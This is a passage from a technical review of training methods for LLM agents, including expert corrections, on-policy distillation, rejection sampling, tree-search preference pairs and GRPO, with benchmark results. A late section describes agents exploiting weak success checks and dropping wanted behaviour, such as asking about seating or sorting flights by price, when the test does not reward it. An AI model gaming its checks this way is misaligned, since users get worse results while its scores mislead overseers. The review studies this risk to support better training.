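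The corrections improved results on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14 percent for a 7B student and 13 percent for a 32B student, compared with training on complete expert demonstrations. The 32B student solved 39.0 percent of the tasks when trained on a mix of 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations, 4.6 percentage points more than when trained on 2,000 demonstrations. The mix also worked better than either kind of data alone. Late handovers seemed slightly more useful than early ones, but the difference was only about eight tasks out of 500.

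Training on the student's own successful attempts did little for the 7B student and made the 32B student much worse. When the researchers trained on the student's turns as well as the expert's, the 32B student's score dropped from 40.0 to 31.8 percent, about where it had started. An attempt that passes the tests ends in a working repair, but it may still contain many turns that nobody should copy. Removing just the 3.6 percent of trajectories that repeated an action three times in a row or read files twenty times in a row raised the 32B student's score by 3.6 points.

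### Scoring the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation lets the student take every turn, and the teacher never acts. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, training compares the probabilities that the two models gave it. The training signal, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) defines it, is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\text{signal}_t = \log\frac{\pi_e(y_t\mid s,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s,\,y_{<t})}$$

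Here $s$ is the state at the start of the turn, and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far in the turn. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely.

Suppose that the student has opened linter.py by mistake, and treat each action as one token.

| Next action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reading linter.py | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.8 |
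| Open config.py | 0.05 | 0.70 | +2.6 |

The student often gets feedback that reading on is a poor choice, but it gets the positive signal for opening config.py only when it tries that, about once in 20 attempts. DAgger would add the right action directly to the training data. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

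On-policy distillation works especially poorly early in training. If a weak student goes wrong in the first few turns, most of what the teacher scores is attempts with little chance of success. In the DAgger study, after about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 13 of a fixed set of 100 SWE-bench tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with DAgger.

The teacher's scores may also become less reliable. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower probability to the student's tokens with every turn. They take this as a sign that the student has reached states unfamiliar to the teacher. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's signal selectively for the same reason.

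Li, Zheng and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger. The teacher takes every turn at first, and its share of turns falls to zero over the first 80 percent of training. Across three simulated environments, this raised the average success rate of a 0.6B student from 11.3 to 15.0 percent and that of a 4B student from 21.1 to 25.4 percent. Fading out the teacher is essential to the gain. With a 1.7B student, it gave a success rate of 19.9 percent, while keeping the teacher's share fixed at 25, 50 or 75 percent gave between 14.8 and 16.1 percent, no better than the 16.1 percent without any teacher turns. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a student with permanent help gets too little practice at recovering alone. The 60 percent floor in the DAgger study may therefore have been too high, but no run there used a lower one.

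Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, question whether unfamiliar states are the main problem. They identified the turns where an untrained student differed most from its teacher and let the teacher take over from there. The teacher finished the task more often than the student had in all three environments: 44.2 percent of the time versus 39.9 in ALFWorld, 10.2 versus 6.1 in WebShop, and 27.5 versus 18.6 in ScienceWorld. It could still act sensibly in those states, but the student did not learn to do so from the teacher's scores.

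They attribute this to the teacher scoring each token without seeing how the attempt ends. One more search looks reasonable at any single turn, so the scores barely discourage it, but a student that always searches once more runs out of turns. Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers while it scored the student's attempt. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give similar scores without seeing the takeover, and used that copy as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

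| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (9B) alone | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Student (4B) before training | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Student after ordinary on-policy distillation | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Student after distillation from the retrained copy | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

These gains are large, but each comes from a single training run. They show that poor scoring causes much of the trouble, but they do not rule out drift. After taking over in ALFWorld and WebShop, the teacher led the student by only about four points and succeeded much less often than it did from a fresh start. Harder tasks and fewer remaining turns could explain some of that drop.

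### When the expert is a person

A teacher model can answer thousands of questions an hour, at any point during training. The DAgger study ran up to 2,560 attempts. If they averaged 40 turns, the teacher supplied up to about 100,000 labels. At a minute per label, a person would need about 1,700 hours, spread over five rounds with retraining in between. Each label may take longer, since the person first has to work out what the agent has done and why. People also cannot give a probability for every token, so they cannot serve as the teacher in the usual form of on-policy distillation.

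People may also give worse answers when they are not controlling the agent. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) asked ten people to teach a robot to push one object away from a cluster. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then trained one policy with 40 more demonstrations and another by watching videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and marking what it should have done. The policies trained with more demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, while those trained with these DAgger-style corrections succeeded 40 percent of the time.

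Five participants later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the labelling interface. The correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement, so the labels did not reliably express what these people would have done. The corrections also required the robot to learn harder manoeuvres, such as backing out of a bad position. This was a small pilot with continuous movements, and the right button on a web page is easier to specify than the right movement. But the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar situation from outside probably applies to web pages too.

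One response is to give people control for longer. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), a person watches the system, takes over when necessary and keeps control until it is back in a safe state. Only the person's recovery actions become training data. Another is to ask for help less often. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot requests help only in states that seem new or likely to end in failure. This reduces the expert's work, but the robot may not request help when it is confident in a wrong action.

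Developers of screen-operating agents already use versions of both ideas. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the current model proposes actions in a live environment, and an annotator accepts one or substitutes a better one. This is efficient because the annotator follows the task from the beginning and sees the result of every choice. But when the annotator replaces a bad click before it happens, the agent never reaches the state that click would have led to, so the data may contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

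The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) addresses this gap by dividing the work between annotators and a teacher model. Annotators replay failed attempts on a phone and correct only the first important error, since most later errors follow from it. The teacher model produces many examples of recovery. It scores the student's steps, takes over for a limited number of turns after several low scores in a row, and then returns control.

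### How good the expert has to be

An expert's labels help only where they are better than the student's own choices, but the expert need not be better overall. In one of Zhao and Yu's experiments, the teacher completed 2.9 percent of WebShop tasks by itself. Ordinary on-policy distillation from this teacher still raised a 4B student from 15.5 to 24.7 percent, perhaps because the teacher judged some individual steps well. With the same teacher, an 8B student fell from 23.6 to 20.3 percent.

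The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher. They can instead use self-distillation, which *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as giving a copy of the student extra information, such as a reference solution, and using that copy as the teacher. A copy given the correct yamllint repair can easily identify rereading linter.py as a waste of time. However, someone or something has to produce the repair first, so reference solutions are available only for tasks that have already been solved.

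## Letting the agent explore and rewarding outcomes

A program can often check whether a flight booking matches the user's request, even if it couldn't have made the booking itself. With such a check, the agent can practise without an expert. It attempts a task, the environment scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The agent's own attempts produce the states it trains on, including those that follow its mistakes, and nobody has to label them. But the agent learns only from what it happens to try, so exploration also leaves gaps in coverage.

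### Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes

The simplest form is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. The agent first copies an expert's successful trajectories, then attempts every training task. Developers add only the successful attempts to the training data and fine-tune the agent again.

The new data is skewed toward easy tasks. If an agent succeeds on three tasks 80 percent, 10 percent and 0.1 percent of the time, six attempts at each produce on average 4.8, 0.6 and 0.006 successes. The easiest task therefore supplies eight examples for every one from the middle task, and the hardest almost never appears. Keeping only one success per task reduces the imbalance, but a task that the agent never solves still adds no examples.

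Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found that this bias toward simpler tasks starts with the expert. GPT-4 solved only about 35 percent of the training tasks in WebShop, mostly simpler ones. A Llama-3-8B agent trained with RFT solved some of the others, but about half of them stayed unsolved. The agent often failed because it stayed on the first page of search results and bought a product there even when all of them were too expensive. GPT-4 sometimes clicked "Next" on these tasks but then failed for another reason, so RFT, which keeps only successful attempts, discarded its examples of the missing skill.

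Their method, EEF, recovers useful steps from such failures by letting the agent take over partway through. If the expert's failed attempt has 12 steps, the agent starts once from the beginning and once each after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 expert actions. If it fails from the beginning but succeeds after two expert actions, those two actions probably helped, so they join the training data, followed by the agent's own successful finish. If it then fails after four expert actions but succeeds after eight, the expert probably did something harmful at step 3 or 4 and repaired it by step 8. Training then covers the actions from step 5 onwards, which gives the agent an example of recovery without teaching it the mistake.

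| Training | WebShop, all expert data | WebShop, a quarter of the data | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the expert's successes | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| ETO | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| RFT, six attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| EEF, six attempts per task | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF with GPT-3.5 data, eleven attempts | 62.0% | 50.0% | not tested |

The fairest comparison is between RFT and EEF with six attempts each, where EEF leads by about five or six points. The bottom row adds both a weaker expert's trajectories and more practice, so it does not show how much the weaker expert contributed. ETO did worse than plain copying here, although it did better than copying in Song and colleagues' experiments. One difference between the setups is that Lan and colleagues banned teleporting in ScienceWorld to make the tasks harder, but that cannot explain the result on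 WebShop.

EEF has two weaknesses. It evaluates each starting point from a single attempt per round, so a lucky success can make a useless action look helpful. It also has to restore the environment to a state partway through an earlier attempt, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible on a live website.

### Preference pairs from a search tree

RFT discards the agent's failed attempts. Developers can instead learn from them by pairing a failure with a success and training with DPO. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) first did this with whole attempts on WebShop. This worked better than RFT, but the trained agent still nearly always chose from the first page of search results, a habit that Lan and colleagues later found in their own agent.

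Agent Q therefore makes the agent explore more systematically, using Monte Carlo tree search. Each web page is a point in the tree where the agent's options branch. At each page the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem. The search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of attempts that took action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action was taken there, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. The agent then continues to the end of the task, and the result is used to update the average for every action it took.

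Suppose that after nine visits to the list of flights, the agent has opened the sorting menu eight times, with four successes, and tried the price filter once, without success. With $c = 1$, the menu scores 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99 and the filter scores 0 + 1.05 = 1.05, so the search tries the filter again. An agent that followed only its averages would have dropped the filter after one bad result. The search still cannot try an action that the model never proposes.

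When the search ends, Agent Q compares actions taken on the same page. It scores each action by combining its average result with the model's own ranking, and two actions form a preference pair if their scores differ by more than a set threshold. These are single-action pairs like those in *Agentic-DPO*, except that the preferred action comes from the agent's own experience.

Putta and colleagues tested the method on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site, where a booking took almost 14 steps on average.

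| Llama-3-70B on OpenTable | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.6% |
| RFT on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| RFT, then pairs of whole attempts | 71.8% |
| RFT, then pairs from tree search | 81.7% |
| The same agent, also searching during use | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came from plain RFT, which accounts for 49 of the 63 points that training added. The finer pairs added ten points more than pairs of whole attempts did. On WebShop, where tasks are about half as long, they added only 0.9 points. Searching during use helped much more there, raising the starting model from 28.6 to 48.4 percent without extra training. Agent Q with search reached 50.5 percent, about the same as the average person. But an agent must be able to undo its actions to search this way, so it cannot try three bookings and keep the best if each one charges a card.

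### Learning from groups of attempts

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, avoids both pairs and search trees. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, give the usual formula for an attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

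The reward $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passes every test and 0 otherwise. The group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes each token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the Kathmandu booking and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, much as ETO blames a whole trajectory, but comparing attempts within the group makes this less crude. All eight attempts begin by typing "Kathmandu" into the same empty form, and their advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on that action cancel. Now suppose four attempts click 2 June and fail, while four click 2 May,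 of which two succeed and two fail because they don't sort by price. The net push is −2.3 on June and +2.3 on May, although nobody marked the date as the mistake.

When all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero. This does no harm if the agent has mastered the task, but on a hard task it means the agent learns nothing from eight failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, all eight attempts fail in only 0.4 percent of groups. At a 10 percent success rate, they all fail in 43 percent of groups, and at 1 percent, in 92 percent.

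Developers sometimes widen the gap by dropping hard tasks. Yao and colleagues removed environments that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two tries, since these were either too difficult or did not work on their system. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on code repairs that ignored tasks if no attempt scored above 0.5, because including them made training less stable. Both choices are sensible, but they leave the agent practising mainly what it or another model can already do.

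GRPO needs new attempts from the current model, while DPO can also use older ones. In chat and mathematics, this difference matters less than expected. Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that DPO does badly in chat with answers written in advance, also tested it with answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model. On a mathematics test, DPO scored 53.7 percent with answers from the starting model and 58.9 percent when the researchers updated the copy every 100 training steps. Updating it at every step did no better, and neither did GRPO. For chat, updating every ten steps was nearly as good as updating at every step. If this carries over to agents, it would save a lot of waiting, since many slow attempts could run in parallel on a slightly outdated copy.

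### Keeping more than one way to succeed

Training on outcomes can also make an agent settle on one strategy when several work. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finding the cheapest flight and 0 for failing. It succeeds through the sorting menu 60 percent of the time and through the price filter 15 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.75. In the simplest model, where each action has its own logit, an action's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for the menu and 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04 for the filter. Both routes earn the same reward, but the menu's logit rises four times as fast because the agent uses the menu four times as often. If the site later removes the sorting menu, the agent may have almost stopped using the filter by then.

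Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, try to keep such alternatives alive. They begin with a successful trajectory, return the environment to a point in the middle of it, and ask a large expert model for different actions. The expert carries out each alternative to the end to see whether it succeeds. The training loss then ranks successful actions above failed ones, as DPO does, but sets a target for how often the agent should use each successful action:

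$$q(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the successful actions keep their original proportions, and with $\alpha = 0$ they become equally likely. The agent initially chooses the menu over the filter by four to one. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the target ratio is the square root of four, or two to one, so the agent still uses the menu more often but also practises using the filter.

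Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with data from a 122-billion-parameter expert model. They tested it on two simple game environments and WebShop. Their coverage score is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Average over three benchmarks | Success rate | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful trajectories | 66% | 0.36 |
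| DPO on the same alternatives | 68% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

The coverage score rises when an agent succeeds more often, so it partly measures success. Dividing it by the success rate gives the number of distinct strategies per success, which is about 0.55 for SFT, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for the new method. By this measure, the new method avoided most of the narrowing that DPO caused, but did not make the agent more varied than it was after SFT. It also raised the success rate. When the researchers changed one action in a successful attempt, the agent trained with the new method recovered 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the DPO agent.

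Direct Diversity Optimization is a hybrid because its alternatives come from an expert rather than the agent's own exploration. Like EEF, it needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. It also counts only the strategies the expert thought to try.

### New solutions, or old ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it could not do before. The sceptical case relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

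$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in only 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore means that the model can solve the problems, even if it rarely does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens to hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. The researchers read samples of the reasoning to check that the correct answers were not lucky guesses. They found that the starting model already assigned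 high probability to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that training had only made known solutions more frequent. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. For example, it might solve one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time before training, then 90 percent and zero afterward. Its average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50.

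Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it means. Once a model solves a problem in even one of eight practice attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is close to 100 percent. More practice on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make rarer solutions to other problems less likely. On two hard benchmarks, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from those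 problems because each failure was scored as −1, which makes the failed answer less likely. GRPO compares each score with the group average, so it would have given zero when every attempt failed.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that the missing element might be interaction over many turns, so evidence from agents is more relevant here. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool, using the same 200 questions for SFT and GRPO. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. On a single attempt, the starting model scored 36 percent and the GRPO agent 34 percent. After 64 attempts, the GRPO agent had solved 81 of 100 questions, the starting model 77 and the SFT agent 73.

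Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak. The GRPO agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. Also, a question that the starting model solves on average once in 200 attempts would usually look impossible after 64. The evidence that GRPO outperforms SFT is stronger, since GRPO solved nine questions that SFT missed and failed only one that SFT solved.

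*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest test so far. On all four main benchmarks, agents trained with GRPO stayed ahead of the starting model as the number of attempts grew, but their lead depended on how many turns they had. The table shows how many tasks Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts.

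| Benchmark | Quarter of the turns: before | Quarter: after GRPO | All turns: before | All: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid puzzle) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the GRPO agent and the starting model in the same states and scored their next actions. The GRPO agent chose the better action in 43 percent of FrozenLake states and 47 percent of programming states, so its individual decisions had not improved. But after the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better action in about two thirds of states on both benchmarks. It finished 38.5 percent of the programming tasks from those states, compared with 22.9 percent for the starting model.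 Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, a skill that expert demonstrations rarely contain.

An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes needs enough turns to do so, which explains the poor results with few turns. Such an agent may also be a bad choice for work in which a first mistake is final. The original training had not covered short turn limits, and varying the limit during training removed most of the problem. On the programming tasks, this change raised the score from 29.2 to 38.1 percent with a quarter of the turns, and from 59.0 to 61.2 percent with all of them.

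On long tasks, the two sides of the dispute nearly agree. Suppose a task takes 30 correct actions, and the starting model picks each one with probability 0.5. It succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the agent succeeds 4 percent of the time. Training only made actions the model already took more likely, yet the starting model would not have completed the full sequence in any realistic number of attempts. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this example. The starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but whole successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained agent.

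Other work suggests the same. *Primitives and Paths* (Qin et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other, even though no example had shown this combination. Yao and colleagues found that an agent's working habits, such as checking results before finishing, predicted success on terminal tasks much better than the specific commands it used.

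*SWE-Master* (2026), however, reports a gain that looks like little more than sharpening. Reinforcement learning raised the share of real software issues that a 32B model solved in one attempt from 57.8 to 61.4 percent, but the share it solved within eight attempts only rose from 70.2 to 70.8 percent. Overall, the evidence supports the view that exploration can combine familiar actions into sequences the agent would practically never have completed otherwise. There is much less evidence that it teaches the agent new actions.

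### Why demonstrations still come first

An agent has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. If it completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If training on some demonstrations raises its success rate to 20 percent, 83 percent of groups will. Putta and colleagues ran into this problem on OpenTable. Their first model never completed a booking, so they switched to a larger one, which still needed a round of RFT before they trained it on pairs.

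Stronger models may not need the demonstrations. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports raising Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8 to 56.4 percent on the same software benchmark through reinforcement learning alone, with about 6,000 training examples. A model that already solves two issues in five has plenty of successes to learn from. Yao and colleagues similarly recommend SFT for weaker models, which must first learn the environment's commands and format, and skip it for models that already know them.

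Demonstrations can also reduce exploration. In the search experiment of Zhai and colleagues, the starting model tried about 40 different sequences of queries in 64 attempts at a question, and the GRPO agent tried 45. After SFT on expert trajectories, the model tried 15. An agent that has learned to do everything the expert's way succeeds more often at first but discovers fewer alternatives. The choice of demonstrations also matters. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites work in which complete, real tool-use trajectories were a much better starting point than synthetic ones stitched together from pieces, and varied data kept the agent exploring.

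### When the check is missing or wrong

For many tasks, no program can check the result. OpenTable offers no such check, so Putta and colleagues had GPT-4-V, a model that can read images, judge the result from the final screen and the list of actions. Such learned judges have the same problems as rubrics and reward models. Training on checkable tasks may slightly improve performance on tasks that can't be checked this way. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics, where answers were checked, and chat, where a reward model scored the responses. It did better in chat than a model trained on chat alone.

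Even when a task has a success check, the check can leave out behavior the designers want. On OpenTable, GPT-4-V had to confirm four things: the right date and time, the right party size, the right contact details, and a click on the final button. Putta and colleagues also wanted the agent to ask the user when the restaurant offered a choice of indoor or outdoor seating. None of the four criteria covers this, so an agent that picks a table at random can still meet them all. Asking takes an extra step and adds no reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve it during training.

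Such gaps are common. Yao and colleagues examined a public collection of about 15,000 practice environments for terminal agents and found at least one flaw in more than 60 percent of them, including tests that were too weak to verify the task or didn't match the instructions. An agent that makes thousands of attempts will probably find shortcuts that a weak test rewards. The researchers removed the flawed environments and those that GPT-5.4 could not solve, and added a small penalty for repeating actions without making progress. With fewer than 30 percent of the original environments, reinforcement learning improved performance about twice as much on one benchmark and 30 percent more on another. Because the experiment changed several things at once, better tests may explain only part of these gains.

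An expert demonstrating a flight booking knows what the user wants and will sort by price even if no one checks. An agent that learned this habit from demonstrations can lose it during practice if the test confirms only the route and dates, because booking the first flight on the list is quicker and scores just as well.

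## Learning from consequences and from generated tasks

An agent's actions have visible effects even on a website that offers no way to check the outcome. When an agent clicks 2 June, the page shows that as the departure date, and an agent that has learned to expect this may be less likely to make that click. Zhang and colleagues, whose preference-pair baseline collapsed, built two training methods on this idea, which they call early experience.

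### Predicting the result or explaining the choice

Both methods start from expert demonstrations. At each expert state $s_i$, where the expert took action $a_i$, the researchers collect $K$ other actions, $a_i^1$ to $a_i^K$. Most come from the model, and some are picked at random from the permitted actions. The researchers carry out each action and record the state $s_i^j$ that follows, without scoring the result.

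State prediction, which the paper calls implicit world modeling, trains the model to write out the resulting state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

The same model then trains on the expert's actions with the usual imitation loss, so what it learned about the environment can influence its choices. For web pages, the model predicts a short summary instead of the full page.

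Self-reflection shows the model the expert's action, the alternatives and all their results, and asks it to explain why the expert's choice was better. Training then teaches the model to produce that explanation, $c_i^j$, followed by the expert's action, from the state alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

In one WebShop example, the expert clicks a $15 blue shirt, and the alternative is a $30 red one. According to the explanation, the red shirt exceeds the user's $20 limit. A lesson about budgets could also apply to products that aren't in any demonstration.

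Seeing the results seems essential. Training Llama-3.1-8B on explanations the model wrote for expert actions without seeing alternatives or their results lowered its success rate on WebShop from 47.3 percent to 25.0 percent, whereas self-reflection raised it to 58.2 percent.

Neither the state-prediction loss nor the self-reflection loss directly teaches the agent to recover from mistakes. After a click on June instead of May, state prediction trains the model to describe a calendar with June selected, and self-reflection trains it to explain why May was the right choice, but neither trains it to go back and select May. Exploration starts from expert states and stops after one action, so the training data don't include the results of a second mistake.

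### Results on unfamiliar tasks

ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks take place in rooms that are absent from the training data.

| Success rate on ALFWorld | Imitation, in domain | Imitation, out of domain | State prediction, out of domain | Self-reflection, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1% | 64.1% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

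State prediction recovered most of the performance that Llama-3.1-8B lost in unfamiliar rooms when trained by imitation. This was the most favourable case, since imitation had left the 8B model 11 points behind the 3B model. Self-reflection added 9 points to the 8B model, and the other gains were between 3 and 7 points.

Extra training may explain part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that every method used the same number of training updates, but their ALFWorld settings seem inconsistent with that. At the stated batch size of 16, one pass through the 189,279 state-prediction examples takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes through the demonstrations take about 2,600.

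Both methods made better use of limited expert data. An eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop, and half on ALFWorld, were enough to beat imitation trained on the full set. On TravelPlanner, which provides only 45 demonstrations, self-reflection raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.2 to 32.2 percent.

Gains were smaller on WebArena, where pages are noisy and can contain hundreds of elements. The researchers tried only five alternatives at each state. On 165 selected tasks, each method raised the same model's score from 4.9 to 8.5 percent (from 8 tasks to 14). With a 70B model, state prediction raised the score from 13.3 to 16.4 percent.

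In some tasks of a function-calling test, a function the agent needs is missing at first, and the agent has to notice. The training tasks always provided every function. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.0 percent of the missing-function tasks before training, 1.3 percent after imitation, 4.0 percent after state prediction and none after self-reflection. These differences amount to a few tasks, but they suggest that trying more actions around expert states does not prepare an agent for a missing function.

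Early experience also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B before and after the same GRPO training.

| Training before GRPO | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | WebShop, before | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 83.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Imitation | 80.5% | 93.8% | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| State prediction | 85.9% | 97.7% | 58.6% | 91.4% |
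| Self-reflection | 85.2% | 98.5% | 58.2% | 89.8% |

On WebShop, GRPO added between 32 and 33 points to each of the three trained models, so early experience kept nearly all of its 11-point lead. GRPO's gain was about three times as large as that lead, so rewards are well worth using where they exist.

### Consequences already in the expert's record

Early experience requires an environment where developers can return to each expert state and try something else. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, avoid this by using the results that demonstrations already contain. Supervised fine-tuning usually leaves the environment's responses out of the loss. Their method, ActObs, puts them back in:

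$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \frac{n_E\,\bar{\ell}_E + \lambda\, n_R\,\bar{\ell}_R}{n_E + \lambda\, n_R}$$

Here $n_E$ is the number of tokens the expert wrote in a demonstration, and $n_R$ is the number that came from the environment. $\bar{\ell}_E$ and $\bar{\ell}_R$ are the average losses on the two kinds of token, where a token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning, and ActObs normally uses $\lambda = 1$. In the study's 50,000 demonstrations of terminal tasks, about 45 percent of the tokens were terminal output, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict.

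The researchers trained two small models with each loss, then gave them all the same GRPO training on other terminal tasks. They tested the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model and loss | One attempt, before GRPO | One attempt, after | At least one success in 16, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 4.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and output | 4.4% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
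| Qwen3-8B, actions only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, actions and output | 7.9% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Before GRPO, predicting the output had no clear benefit. After GRPO, the 4B model did better with it on a single attempt. The 8B model did slightly worse with it on a single attempt, but solved 24 tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 21 without it. This lead is small, and the reported standard errors do not cover variation between training runs. The 4B model's lead after GRPO was clearer on code-editing tasks unlike the training data, 13.9 percent against 9.7 percent.

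Training on actions alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before fine-tuning. After GRPO, the ActObs models also varied more in the later parts of their commands, such as options and file paths, so repeated attempts can cover more possibilities. Making the other 8B model's choices more random did not have the same effect.

Learning to predict output first and then to act gave no such advantage at 16 attempts. The same order worked for state prediction in early experience, possibly because early experience includes the results of actions the expert did not take. ActObs, by contrast, can teach a booking agent what follows a click on 2 June only if an expert clicked that date in the recorded demonstrations.

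### Four sources of new practice

Neither approach adds new tasks, so an agent trained on flight bookings still gets no practice with visa forms. Several projects generate the tasks as well:

- EXIF, which Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, lets a model explore an environment and then writes tasks that match what it did.
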